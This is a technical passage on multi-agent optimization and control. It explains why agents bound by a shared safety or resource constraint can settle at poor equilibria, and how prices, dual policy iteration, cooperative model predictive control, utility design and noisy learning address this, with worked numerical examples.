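Once a team knows its safe set, it needs the most rewarding joint policy among those that never leave the set. No agent can ensure this alone, because whether its action keeps the team in the set depends on what the others do. This shared constraint changes what counts as an equilibrium, and it can cause the agents to stop at a poor joint policy even when the objective is smooth and concave.

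### Equilibria under a shared constraint

Let F be the set of joint policies that meet the constraint. A joint policy π in F is a generalized Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better alone without breaking the constraint:

J(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ J(π) for every agent i and every πᵢ′ with (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) in F

If F contains every joint policy, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. A smaller F leaves each agent fewer alternatives, so a joint policy can meet this definition without being an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

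For example, suppose two agents draw power from a supply of 1, and agent 2 makes twice as good use of it as agent 1:

maximize u₁ + 2u₂ subject to u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ 0

The optimum gives agent 2 the whole supply, for a value of 2. If agent 1 instead draws 0.7 and agent 2 draws 0.3, the value is 1.3. Neither agent can draw more without exceeding the supply, and drawing less would lower the value, so this is an equilibrium. So is every other point on the line u₁ + u₂ = 1. The values on the line range from 1, when agent 1 draws everything, to 2, when agent 2 does.

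If both agents start at 0 and take turns, the one that moves first takes the whole supply. The value is 1 if agent 1 moves first and 2 if agent 2 does, and later rounds change nothing.

Only the shared constraint makes the equilibrium at (0.7, 0.3) suboptimal, since the objective is linear. If each agent had its own limit of 1 instead, the only equilibrium would be for both to draw 1, which would also be the optimum. Radner's argument for such cases adds up the effects of the agents' separate changes, none of which can be an improvement at an equilibrium. Moving from (0.7, 0.3) to the optimum under the shared constraint requires agent 1 to draw 0.7 less, which lowers the objective by 0.7, and agent 2 to draw 0.7 more, which raises it by 1.4. Agent 2's change is an improvement, but the equilibrium condition does not cover it because agent 2 cannot make it alone.

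*The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) analyzes the same problem for any number of agents. If the objective is linear and rises with every agent's use, every division of the whole supply is an equilibrium. If one agent produces 1 per unit and the others produce ε, an equilibrium that gives everything to one of the others is worth ε times the optimum, and ε can be as close to zero as we like. The loss is limited only if the agents are similar. If an extra unit is always worth between α and β, whoever uses it, every equilibrium is worth at least α/β of the optimum. In the earlier example this bound is one half, and the worst equilibrium attains it.

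### Prices and penalties

A designer can steer the agents towards a better equilibrium by putting a price on the shared resource. Every generalized Nash equilibrium of a problem like this one has a price for each agent, called a Lagrange multiplier, at which the agent would be content with its present share. At (0.7, 0.3), the price is 1 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If both agents must face the same price, the optimum is the only equilibrium left. At a price of 2, agent 1 draws nothing and agent 2 is willing to take the whole supply.

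An equilibrium with equal prices is called a variational equilibrium. Kulkarni's results imply that such an equilibrium is always team-optimal when the shared objective is concave. But Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026) point out in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria* that equal prices do not follow from the agents' individual choices. The designer has to impose them, and most algorithms reach an equilibrium that depends on their starting point.

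The designer can also fix a price in advance. If each unit costs 1.5, agent 1 loses by drawing any power, so agents that take turns reach the optimum from any starting point. But a price below 1 would leave all the equilibria in place, and one above 2 would leave the supply unused. The designer therefore needs to know roughly how much the best use of the resource is worth.

A third option is to drop the constraint and penalize violations. *Game-Theoretic Safe Multi-Agent Motion Planning with Reachability Analysis* (Mai, Liwang and colleagues, 2025) does this for collisions between robots, which then take turns adjusting their plans until they reach an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the power example, suppose the team loses 50 times the square of any excess over the supply. The objective is still smooth and concave, and no shared constraint keeps the agents from reaching the optimum. If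 agent 1 starts out drawing the whole supply, the agents shift it to agent 2 a hundredth at a time. After about 100 rounds, agent 1 draws nothing and agent 2 draws 1.02.

The team exceeds the supply throughout this process and still exceeds it by 2% at the end. Doubling the penalty would halve the excess but double the number of rounds. For a power supply, the designer can allow for the excess by setting the limit slightly below the actual supply. Allowing for it is harder when the constraint is a safe set, because a team that leaves the set may be unable to return.

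### Dual policy iteration

Li and Azizan enforce the constraint directly. In their full method, called dual policy iteration, each agent has a safety policy and a task policy. The agents improve their safety policies with the agent-by-agent update for the safety value, without regard to reward. The safety policies together determine a safety value V and a safe set S. The agents act on their task policies, which are designed to gain reward inside S and match the safety policies outside it.

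Inside S, each agent's choice depends on what the others are doing. If they play u₋ᵢ in state x, agent i's allowed actions are

Aᵢ(x, u₋ᵢ) = { uᵢ : V(f(x, (uᵢ, u₋ᵢ))) ≥ 0 }

These are the actions after which the team could still switch to its safety policies and stay safe forever. It never has to switch, because taking an allowed action at every step keeps it in S. The team can therefore ensure safety over the whole future by checking only the next state at each step.

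Each round of the method has five steps:

1. The agents improve their safety policies with one or more agent-by-agent updates. This gives a new V and a safe set at least as large as the previous one.
2. In every state outside the previous safe set, the agents copy their safety policies into their task policies.
3. The designer evaluates the task policies by computing W(x), the discounted total reward from each state x.
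4. In every state of the new safe set, the agents take turns in random order. Each picks the allowed action with the highest r(x, u) + γW(f(x, u)), where r is the reward for the current step and γ is a discount factor.
5. In every state outside the new safe set, the agents copy their safety policies again.

Li and Azizan prove that an agent choosing greedily cannot leave the next agent without a safe action, because every agent can always keep its present action.

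When the method first finds a safe set, the task policies are copies of the safety policies. The safety policies keep the team in the set, so the current joint action is safe and the first agent can keep its part of it. Any allowed action the first agent picks is safe in combination with the others' current actions, so the next agent can also keep its current action. The same argument applies to each remaining agent in turn.

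In later rounds, no state's safety value has fallen, so a joint action that was safe before is still safe. In states that have newly entered the safe set, the agents have just copied their safety policies, so the argument for the first round applies again.

The argument depends on the agents taking turns. Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bears the Burden?*, describe two delivery robots approaching a narrow corridor. If both are waiting, either can safely enter as long as the other keeps waiting, but if they chose at the same time, both would enter and collide.

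Even if an agent always has an allowed action, it may have only one. Suppose the team's reward is 5 if the loaded robot goes through first, 2 if the empty one does, and 0 if both wait. If the empty robot is going first, the loaded robot is only allowed to wait. The empty robot could wait too, but that would reduce the reward from 2 to 0. The team is therefore stuck at 2, just as the agents sharing a power supply can be stuck at a value of 1. If both robots wait at first, the random order determines whether the team ends up with 5 or 2.

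### What the convergence theorem covers

Li and Azizan prove that dual policy iteration converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium. The safety policies do not depend on the task policies, so they settle first, at a Nash equilibrium of the safety value. This fixes the safe set and the allowed joint actions. After that, the reward from each state in the safe set never falls, by the same argument as for the safety value, and the task policies settle when no agent can raise the reward alone.

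The equilibrium holds for a problem that Li and Azizan define using the final safe set S. The objective is the discounted reward for starting states inside S and the safety value for those outside, and the constraint is that the team never leaves S. No agent can raise this objective by changing only its own task policy, even in many states at once, without breaking the constraint. The task policies also have the same safe set, S, as the safety policies.

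None of this guarantees the highest reward. A team may lose reward because S is too small and forces detours, and it can lose more because its task policies form a poor equilibrium within S.

### Experiments with neural networks

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, exact evaluation and exact choices of the best action. Li and Azizan's practical algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), drops all of these assumptions and uses neural networks. Each agent has one network for its task policy and one for its safety policy. The team has two networks that estimate future reward and two that estimate the safety value, and MADAC uses the lower estimate from each pair.

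When actions are continuous, MADAC cannot list the allowed ones, so it adds a penalty to each agent's training objective. The penalty's weight rises while the estimated safety value, averaged over sampled states in the safe set, is negative. If the estimates were exact, a single unsafe state in the sample would make this average negative, because safe paths score exactly 0 under Li and Azizan's definition. But a network can give safe states positive scores, which can cancel out the negative scores of unsafe ones.

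In the finite version, a designer could find the safe set first and train the task policies afterwards. Li and Azizan advise against this for neural networks because a safety network trained only on the cautious behaviour of the safety policies would have to evaluate unfamiliar states and actions from reward-seeking agents.

The MADAC experiments used three simulated robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. The agents are groups of joints on the same robot, which have to coordinate to make it walk.

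| Robot | Division of the joints | Safety requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2 agents with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3, speed at most 2.5 |
| Walker2D | 2 agents with 3 joints each, or 3 with 2 | torso height between 1.0 and 1.8, speed at most 1.5 |
| Ant | 2 agents with 4 joints each, or 4 with 2 | torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, limited tilt, no contact with zigzag walls |

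Li and Azizan trained each algorithm with five random seeds in each of the six configurations. HAPPO and HASAC update one agent at a time and ignore the safety requirements. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian limit the expected total cost of violations.

HAPPO and HASAC heavily violated the requirements on every task. They got more reward than MADAC on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, where exceeding the speed limit increases reward. On Ant, MADAC got about as much reward as HASAC and much more than HAPPO, with far fewer violations than either.

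MADAC also earned much higher rewards than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian on all three robots. MAPPO-Lagrangian was about as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but violated the requirements more often on the other two. MACPO never learned to avoid violations completely, even on HalfCheetah.

Some of MADAC's advantage in reward may come from its base algorithm rather than from how it handles safety. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old experience, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, like HAPPO, learn only from fresh data. HASAC got much higher reward than HAPPO on Ant even though neither has a constraint, so the base algorithm matters there. Testing a version of MADAC built on HAPPO would have separated the two effects.

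The experiments also do not measure how far MADAC's policies are from the global optimum. HASAC's higher reward cannot serve as a benchmark because it comes from breaking the speed limits. Li and Azizan did not compare MADAC with a single agent controlling all the robot's joints, which would be more informative. This test is practical because each robot has only six or eight joints to control, and a large gap between the two would suggest that dividing the joints had led to a poor equilibrium.

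They acknowledge that MADAC does not in general inherit the strict convergence guarantees, but they still consider the theory a valuable guide to designing the training objectives. MADAC's good practical performance supports this view, but it is not evidence that MADAC reaches a generalized Nash equilibrium. Testing that would require retraining one agent at a time against the final policies of the others and checking whether any agent improved.

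### Shared budgets for average cost

MACPO, the multi-agent version of constrained policy optimization, instead limits the expected total cost. Agents change their policies one after another, each by only a small amount, and every update is meant to raise the reward while keeping the expected cost within the limit. Li and Azizan note that this approach has no proof of convergence and generally assumes that the team starts within the limit. It also allows violations as long as they are rare enough on average.

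A budget for average cost is also a shared constraint, so it can create the same kind of bad equilibria as the power supply. Cao and colleagues try to choose among these equilibria by dividing the penalty for the team's total cost unevenly. A common multiplier λ rises when the team exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. Each of the N agents has a share ρᵢ of the responsibility and incurs a penalty of Nλρᵢ per unit of cost, which equals λ when the shares are equal.

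For example, suppose two agents earn u₁ − u₁²/2 and 2u₂ − u₂²/2 and share a budget of u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If they bear equal responsibility for the budget constraint, agent 2 uses the whole budget and they earn 1.5 in total. If agent 1 bears only a quarter of the responsibility, each uses half the budget and they earn 1.25 in total. Cao and colleagues prove that, under certain convexity conditions, changing the shares of responsibility moves the team smoothly from one equilibrium to another without changing the value of any constraint that is at its limit.

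Equal shares are best in this example. Kulkarni's analysis shows that they maximize the total reward whenever each agent's reward is concave and depends only on its own use of the resource. Unequal shares can therefore help only if one of these conditions fails or the agents have not reached an equilibrium.

Cao and colleagues' method learns the shares by simulating a few training updates and checking how they affect the total reward. It achieved the highest average reward in all four test tasks. In one task, three buildings shared a limit on grid electricity use. Learned shares raised the total comfort score from −16,870 with equal shares to −14,510, and average use stayed just within the limit.

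In a run that Cao and colleagues examined closely, the method gave the largest shares to two buildings that were cooling too much. These buildings could have improved their own comfort by cooling less, whatever the others did, so the team with equal shares was not at an equilibrium. The gain in this run seems to come more from correcting unfinished training than from selecting a better equilibrium. It is also sensitive to the settings, since three of the six nearby settings they tried did worse than equal shares.

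In a driving task, the budget was one safety event per 1,000 steps. The learned shares reduced the average from 1.017 events to 0.890, which meets the budget. But the standard deviation across six training runs was 0.407, so some runs probably exceeded the budget.

### Keeping the constraint during the search

MADAC violated the safety requirements during training. On HalfCheetah, it learned to run too fast before it learned to slow down. Such violations do not matter in a simulator, but some systems have to search for an equilibrium while they operate. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) gives a method that satisfies the shared constraint throughout the search if the starting point satisfies it.

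Each agent continuously adjusts its decision in the direction that most improves its own objective, minus a correction that depends on the price of the shared constraint. Let s be the slack, the amount by which the team is below a limit. The agents set their prices so that

ds/dt ≥ −αs

where α is a positive constant. The slack can then shrink no faster than e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. With α = 1 per second, a team with a slack of 0.5 still has at least 0.18 after one second. The prices are kept as low as this condition permits, and agents exchange them with their neighbours until they all agree. The method therefore ends at a variational equilibrium, which for a concave shared objective is the team optimum.

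The power example shows how this differs from updating one agent at a time. Suppose agent 1 draws the whole supply and both agents face the same price λ. Agent 1 changes its use at the rate 1 − λ and agent 2 at the rate 2 − λ. The lowest price that keeps the total from rising is 1.5. At that price, agent 1's use falls at a rate of 0.5 and agent 2's rises at the same rate, so agent 2 has the whole supply after two units of time. Agent 1's reduction alone would lower the objective, so an agent-by-agent update would never make it. It happens here because both agents change at once in response to a common price.

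This example illustrates the mechanism but does not meet the assumptions of the convergence theorem. The theorem requires "strong monotonicity", which for a shared objective means that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount μ in every direction. The example's objective is linear, so it does not curve at all. The theorem also requires linearly independent constraints, but the example has three constraints on two numbers, which cannot be linearly independent. If θ bounds how quickly the agents' gradients change, the theorem guarantees convergence for α > θ²/(4μ). A smaller α makes the agents more cautious near the limit, but the proof does not cover values at or below this threshold.

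Meng and colleagues simulated four companies that supply three markets of limited capacity. A standard method that adjusts decisions and prices together exceeded a capacity limit at first, then returned within it. An interior-point method, which adds a penalty that grows without bound near the limit, moved away from the equilibrium even when it started there, and returned only as the penalty faded. The barrier method stayed within the limits and remained at the equilibrium when it started there. Meng and colleagues also extended the barrier method to agents that know only their neighbours' decisions, and to agents that control acceleration instead of setting their decisions directly.

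The guarantee covers only linear constraints and continuous time, and it assumes that each agent makes a single decision instead of choosing a policy for every state. These assumptions suit power or bandwidth sharing but not collision avoidance, because a minimum distance between two vehicles becomes a linear constraint only after someone has decided which goes first.

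## When each agent has its own objective

Agents in a control system often have separate objectives, even when one designer builds them all. In a chemical plant, for example, one controller may regulate a reactor and another the column that separates the reactor's products, each with an objective that penalizes deviations in its own unit. The designer can keep these objectives or replace them, and this choice affects how good the agents' equilibrium is.

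### Controllers that exchange plans

In model predictive control, a controller uses a model at each time step to find the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost over a fixed number of future steps. It applies only the first action, then plans again from the new state. In distributed model predictive control, several local controllers each plan some of the plant's inputs. Pannocchia, in *Distributed Model Predictive Control*, gives two reasons for dividing the work. Planning everything at once may take more computing power than is available between decisions, and companies often find small local controllers easier to coordinate and maintain.

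Pannocchia distinguishes three designs. Decentralized controllers ignore the effects of their actions on each other's units. Noncooperative controllers model these effects and exchange their plans, but each minimizes only its local cost. Cooperative controllers also exchange plans, but each minimizes the plant-wide cost, a weighted sum of all the local costs.

Noncooperative controllers usually plan in rounds. In each round, every controller computes its best plan given the others' latest plans, then shares it. If the plans stop changing, each is a best response to the others, so the controllers have reached a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium need not be Pareto optimal, meaning that another joint plan might do better on one controller's objective without doing worse on any other's.

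Consider a plant with two units whose deviations from target are x₁ and x₂. Each controller's action affects its neighbour's unit 1.5 times as strongly as its own:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + u₁ + 1.5u₂

x₂⁺ = 0.9x₂ + 1.5u₁ + u₂

Here x₁⁺ and x₂⁺ are the deviations one step later. If the controllers do nothing, both deviations shrink by 10% per step. Suppose each controller plans one step ahead and minimizes the square of its unit's next deviation plus the square of its own action.

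If the deviations start at 1 and −1, controller 1's best response is u₁ = −(0.9 + 1.5u₂)/2, and controller 2's is the mirror image. Starting from zero, controller 1's plan goes to −0.45, then −0.79, and converges to −1.8, while controller 2's converges to 1.8. The next deviations are 1.8 and −1.8. The objective each controller is trying to minimize ends up at 6.48, although it would have been 0.81 if both had done nothing.

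The same thing happens at every later step, so after ten steps the deviations are 357 times their original size. The plant is stable when left alone, and the controllers' exchange converges every time, but the two controllers together make the plant unstable. Each action that corrects one unit disturbs the other even more, so the other controller responds with a larger action.

If both controllers minimized the sum of the two costs, they would choose 0.36 and −0.36. Each would push its own unit slightly further from the target because this helps the neighbouring unit more than it harms its own. The deviations would fall to 0.72 and −0.72, and each controller's cost would be 0.648, a tenth of its cost at the equilibrium.

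*Coordinating Multiple Optimization-Based Controllers* (Rawlings and Stewart, 2007) attributes this kind of instability to competition between the controllers. Better information would not help, since each controller already knows exactly how the others affect it. The paper illustrates three cases with two controllers. In the first, the equilibrium is close to the plant-wide optimum, and the exchange probably works well. In the second, the equilibrium is far from the optimum. In the third, it is close but unstable, so the plans move away from it during the exchange until they reach the input limits. In the two-unit plant, this happens if a controller's effect on its neighbour is more than twice its effect on its own unit.

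Rawlings and Stewart also report simulations of three small processes, which Venkat had studied earlier. The table gives the extra cost of each design over a single central controller.

| Design | Distillation column | Reactor and separator | Mathematical example, unstable without control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | unstable | unstable | 98% |
| Noncooperative | unstable | unstable | 98% |
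| Cooperative, 1 round | 269% | 6% | 14% |
| Cooperative, 10 rounds | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Exchanging plans made almost no difference while the controllers kept their local objectives, but changing those objectives stabilized both processes that had been unstable.

### The four-area power network

*Distributed MPC Strategies With Application to Power System Automatic Generation Control* (Venkat, Hiskens and colleagues, 2008) tested these designs on simulated electricity networks. Each network consists of areas with their own generators and customers, joined by transmission lines. When demand changes in one area, the frequency changes in all of them. Each area's controller adjusts its generators to restore the frequency and the planned power flows between areas.

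In the four-area network, demand rose by 25% in area 2 and fell by 25% in area 3 at the same time. With noncooperative controllers, the generator settings in these two areas switched repeatedly between their upper and lower limits, and the network became unstable. Cooperative controllers stabilized it. Their cost was within 26% of a central controller's with one round of planning per time step, and within 4% with five.

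Noncooperative control was stable in a two-area network, but its cost was nearly 18% higher than that of cooperative control with one round. When area 1 could also adjust the line between the two areas, noncooperative control remained stable but took nearly 400 seconds to absorb a disturbance, compared with less than 80 for cooperative control.

Venkat and colleagues chose large disturbances so that the generators would reach their limits. They note that a real operator would respond to a 25% change in demand with emergency measures such as cutting off customers. The simulations are therefore better evidence that competition can destabilize a network than of how often it would do so.

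### Stability after any number of rounds

Cooperative controllers may not have time to finish planning before the next action is due. Stewart, Venkat and colleagues prove in *Cooperative distributed model predictive control* that the controllers can stop after any number of rounds and still keep a linear plant stable.

In their scheme, all the controllers plan at the same time. With two controllers and current plans u₁ and u₂, controller 1 finds the plan u₁* that minimizes the plant-wide cost V given u₂, and controller 2 finds u₂* given u₁. Adopting both new plans at once could raise the cost, so the controllers take a weighted average of the two separate changes, with positive weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1. Because V is convex,

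V(average) ≤ w₁V(u₁*, u₂) + w₂V(u₁, u₂*) ≤ V(u₁, u₂)

So no round raises the plant-wide cost. V is also smooth and strictly convex, and each controller has its own input limits. The rounds therefore converge to the plan a central controller would choose, for much the same reason that Radner's theorem holds.

The proof of stability starts from the plan left over from the previous time step. Each controller deletes the action it has just applied and adds a zero at the end. V already includes the cost of leaving the plant alone after the planning horizon, so adding the zero does not change the total. The leftover plan therefore costs exactly as much as the previous plan minus the cost of the step just taken, and further rounds can only lower this. V keeps falling as long as the plant is away from its target, so the deviations shrink to zero at an exponential rate. (If parts of the plant are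 unstable without control, the plans must also bring those parts to zero by the end of the horizon.)

In the two-unit plant, starting from plans of zero, one round with equal weights reduces the deviations from 1 to 0.87. Ten rounds reduce them to 0.76, close to the 0.72 that a central controller would achieve.

Stewart and colleagues simulated a plant with two reactors and a separator. After one round of cooperative control, the control objective (lower is better) was 77% higher than under central control, and after ten rounds it was 10% higher. Noncooperative control was stable in this case but gave a value 166% higher than central control, and decentralised control gave a value about 100 times as high.

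The scheme can stop short of the optimum when the controllers share a constraint, such as a limited supply of steam, just as two agents sharing a power supply can. Pannocchia points out that the plant then remains stable but may perform worse than it could. Stewart and colleagues address this by letting each controller plan all the inputs that appear in the shared constraint. One controller can then reduce its own use and increase its neighbour's in a single step, as in a block update.

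Limits on the plant's state, such as a maximum temperature, can also keep the controllers from reaching the optimum. With nonlinear plants the cost may not be convex, so averaging two plans that each lower the cost can raise it. Pannocchia describes a later version of the scheme that discards the least effective of the new plans until the cost falls. This keeps the cost from rising, but the controllers may still settle at a local minimum.

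### When the agents keep their own costs

A designer cannot replace the agents' cost functions if the agents belong to different owners, such as companies that charge electric vehicles from the same grid. *Stability Filters for Receding-Horizon Games* (Tatarenko and Bemporad, 2026) keeps these functions and corrects the resulting actions. At each step, the method computes the agents' variational equilibrium and checks whether it would bring the plant closer to a steady state at a prescribed rate. If not, a filter replaces the equilibrium with the nearest joint plan that would.

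Such a plan always exists under their assumptions, because the plant is linear and stable without control, so holding the inputs at their steady-state values brings it closer to steady state. If the prescribed rate in the two-unit plant is the rate at which the plant settles by itself, the filter replaces the actions −1.8 and 1.8 with zeros. This stops the deviations from growing, but each controller still has a cost of 0.81, compared with 0.648 under cooperative control.

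The filtered plan is generally not an equilibrium, so an agent could gain by departing from it. Tatarenko and Bemporad prove that this gain shrinks to zero as the plant settles. In their simulation with three agents, the filter changed the equilibrium actions only during the first six steps. The method does not yet cover plants that are unstable without control. It also does not yet cover constraints on the state, which is the form safety requirements usually take.

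Patra, Jain and Hota (2026), in *Robust Receding Horizon Games with Additive Uncertainty*, prove convergence without such a filter for agents that each track a target. Their proof relies on these tracking costs forming a potential game.

### Potential games and marginal contributions

In a potential game, each agent i has its own utility Uᵢ, but there is one function Φ, the potential, that changes by the same amount as the agent's utility whenever that agent changes its action alone:

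Uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here a is a joint action and a₋ᵢ is the part chosen by everyone except agent i. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give this example:

| Joint action | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| A, B | −1 | −2 | 0 |
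| B, A | −5 | −4 | −6 |
| B, B | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If agent 1 alone switches from (A, A) to (B, A), its utility falls by 10, and so does the potential. The agents have different utilities, but their equilibria are the same as if they all maximized Φ. The joint action with the highest potential, (A, A), is therefore an equilibrium. So is (B, B), because any change by one agent lowers the potential from 2.

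A designer can use this structure to divide a team objective W among the agents. The usual method gives each agent its marginal contribution, the difference between the team's value with the agent and without it:

Uᵢ(a) = W(a) − W(∅, a₋ᵢ)

The symbol ∅ means that agent i does nothing. The subtracted term does not depend on agent i's action, so when that agent changes its action, Uᵢ and W change by the same amount. W is therefore a potential function for the game, and the team optimum is an equilibrium.

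For the same reason, marginal contributions produce exactly the same equilibria as giving every agent the whole of W, so they do not remove any poor ones. The advantage of marginal contributions is that an agent can often compute its own using only local information.

For example, suppose two cameras guard a site. Camera 1 can watch the gate or the yard, and camera 2 can watch the gate or the shed. Watching the gate is worth 1.01, the yard 1 and the shed 0.01, and a second camera on the same place adds nothing. The total values are:

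| | Camera 2 watches the gate | Camera 2 watches the shed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 watches the gate | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Camera 1 watches the yard | 2.01 | 1.01 |

Each camera can compute its marginal contribution by checking only whether the other is watching the same place. The total is highest when camera 1 watches the yard and camera 2 watches the gate. But if camera 1 starts at the gate and camera 2 at the shed, neither can raise the total by moving alone, so they stay there with about half the highest total.

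A different utility can remove this equilibrium. Suppose cameras watching the same place share its value equally. Camera 2 then earns 0.505 by moving from the shed to the gate, although the move lowers the total slightly. Camera 1 now also earns 0.505 at the gate, so it moves to the yard, and the cameras reach the optimum.

Equal sharing can also lower the total value. If each of the two cameras can watch either a gate worth 3 or a yard worth 1, each earns 1.5 when both watch the gate, so neither moves to the yard. The total is 3 instead of the 4 they would get by watching one each, and this optimum is not an equilibrium. Rewarding each camera for its marginal contribution would lead to the optimum here.

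No utility is best in every case, so researchers compare utilities by their worst cases over a class of problems. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) gives formulas for these worst cases under equal sharing and marginal contributions, and a method for finding the utility with the best guarantee. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) compares such optimal utilities with giving every agent the team's objective. On a range of generated problems, the optimal utilities never had a worse guarantee and often had a better one.

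### The price of anarchy

The usual measure for these worst cases is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the value of the worst equilibrium and the value of the optimum. It is 1.02/2.01, or about 51%, for the two cameras with marginal contributions. (When agents minimize costs, the ratio is at least 1 instead of at most 1.)

For some objectives, the price of anarchy is always at least one half. The objective W must be zero when no agent acts, must never decrease when an action is added, and must be submodular. Submodular functions have diminishing returns, meaning that an action adds no more value to a set of actions than to any subset of that set. For example, the total value of what a group of cameras watches is submodular, because a camera adds less when others already cover part of its view.

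Singh and Brown (2026), in *Truncated Noisy Best-Response Algorithms*, prove an inequality for two agents from which the bound follows quickly. Let a* be the optimum and e any equilibrium, and let W(a₁*) be the value when agent 1 plays its part of the optimum and agent 2 does nothing. Because returns diminish, the two parts of the optimum are worth at least as much separately as together:

W(a*) ≤ W(a₁*) + W(a₂*)

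Adding the other agent's equilibrium action to each part cannot lower its value:

W(a₁*) + W(a₂*) ≤ W(a₁*, e₂) + W(e₁, a₂*)

Each term on the right is the value after one agent leaves the equilibrium alone. Neither can exceed W(e), so

W(a*) ≤ 2W(e)

Every equilibrium is therefore worth at least half the optimum. The same bound holds for any number of agents.

An equilibrium that only just meets such a bound tends to be fragile. In the camera example, each camera would lose only 0.01 if it alone switched to its optimal action. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves a general version for congestion games, in which agents choose resources, such as roads, that get worse as more agents use them. In any game that attains the worst possible ratio for its class, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and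 its optimal one. The paper also gives a way to compute how the guarantee improves as agents prefer their equilibrium actions more strongly.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by studying how agents learn. It proves that a broad family of smooth learning rules avoids the worst equilibrium from almost every starting point in standard examples of worst-case congestion games.

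Fragility does not help agents that keep their current action when they are indifferent between it and another. Also, not all bad equilibria are fragile. When the two robots carrying a load both turn right, for example, either would make the outcome much worse by switching alone.

### Escaping with noise

Agents can leave a poor equilibrium if they sometimes choose an action that is not their best response. In log-linear learning, a randomly chosen agent updates its action in each round, and picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(βUᵢ). With β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows it approaches a best response. In a potential game, the long-run share of rounds that the agents spend at a joint action a is

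exp(βΦ(a)) / (sum of exp(βΦ(a′)) over all joint actions a′)

These shares are stable because they make moves between any two joint actions equally frequent in both directions. If two joint actions differ only in one agent's choice, the ratio of the probability of moving to the one with the higher potential to the probability of moving back equals the ratio of their shares.

When β is large, the agents spend nearly all of their time at the optimum. But every joint action has a positive share of the time, so the agents keep returning to each one, including the worst.

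If the two robots use log-linear learning with β = 5 and the safety value of the starting state as their shared objective, then in the long run they turn left together in 98.3% of rounds and right together in 1.7%. They turn opposite ways, driving the load straight into the obstacle, about once in 96,000 rounds.

If the robots start at "both right", they can reach "both left" only by turning opposite ways first. The probability that a robot switches sides is about 1 in 3,300 per round, and half the time it then switches back, so reaching "both left" takes about 6,600 rounds on average. With β = 10, the long-run share of "both left" rises to 99.97%, but getting there takes about 22 million rounds. In a simulator the only drawback is the wait, but real robots would also have to crash to learn.

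Maddux and colleagues give the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes to bring the expected potential within ε of its maximum in general potential games. The bound grows polynomially with 1/ε but exponentially with the number of agents. They note that the exponential growth is unavoidable without further assumptions, since maximizing the potential is NP-hard. If the agents are interchangeable, the bound is polynomial in their number.

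Singh and Brown limit the noise so that agents do not visit the worst joint actions. In each round, a randomly chosen agent picks at random among the actions whose utility is within a tolerance τ of its best response. They study two agents with marginal-contribution utilities and a submodular objective, scaled so that the optimum is worth 1, and a tolerance below 0.5. Depending on the starting point and chance, the agents eventually settle on one joint action or on a set of joint actions that they keep revisiting. Singh and Brown prove these bounds:

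| Where the agents end up | Lowest value they keep revisiting | Highest value they keep revisiting |
|---|---|---|
| One joint action | above 1/2 + τ | the same |
| A set without the optimum | above 1/2 − τ/2 | above 1/2 + τ |
| A set with the optimum | at least 1/2 − 3τ/2 | 1 |

The bound for a single joint action e follows from the inequality used for the price of anarchy. It implies that W(a₁*, e₂) and W(e₁, a₂*) add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. If the agents stay at e forever, switching to that joint action must be more than τ worse than staying, so W(e) is above 1/2 + τ.

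The bounds are also linked. If the set with the optimum includes especially poor joint actions, any set without the optimum must include an especially good one.

One of Singh and Brown's examples has three actions per agent and these values:

| | Agent 2 plays 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Without noise, the agents can get stuck at a value of 0.51. With a tolerance of 0.1, agent 1 may switch to action 1, which lowers the value only to 0.5. Agent 2's best response is then action 1, which leads to the optimum. The agents stay there because the best alternative is 0.2 worse. With a tolerance of 0.2, they can also leave the optimum, and they end up revisiting all nine joint actions.

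The right tolerance thus depends on the game. Singh and Brown also simulated two larger games with 50 actions per agent. In one, the agents would lose little by switching from the worst equilibrium to their optimal actions, and moderate noise led them to the optimum. In the other, they would lose much more, and the average value began to fall as soon as the noise was strong enough to move them out of that equilibrium.

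These guarantees cover only two agents. The proofs rely on the fact that two agents can get from any joint action to any other in at most two changes. Singh and Brown report that they have found no straightforward extension to larger teams.

### Why half the best value may be unsafe

Singh and Brown call their lower bounds "safety" guarantees, but the bounds limit how low the team's value can fall, and a team with a high value can still violate a safety requirement.

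The bound of one half also requires diminishing returns, but many safety objectives have increasing returns. In the plant with two tanks, opening one valve achieves nothing while the other is closed, but makes the plant safe once the other is open. If a safe plant is worth 1 and an unsafe one 0, keeping both valves closed is an equilibrium worth 0. The price of anarchy is then 0, so an equilibrium is not guaranteed to achieve any positive fraction of the optimal value.

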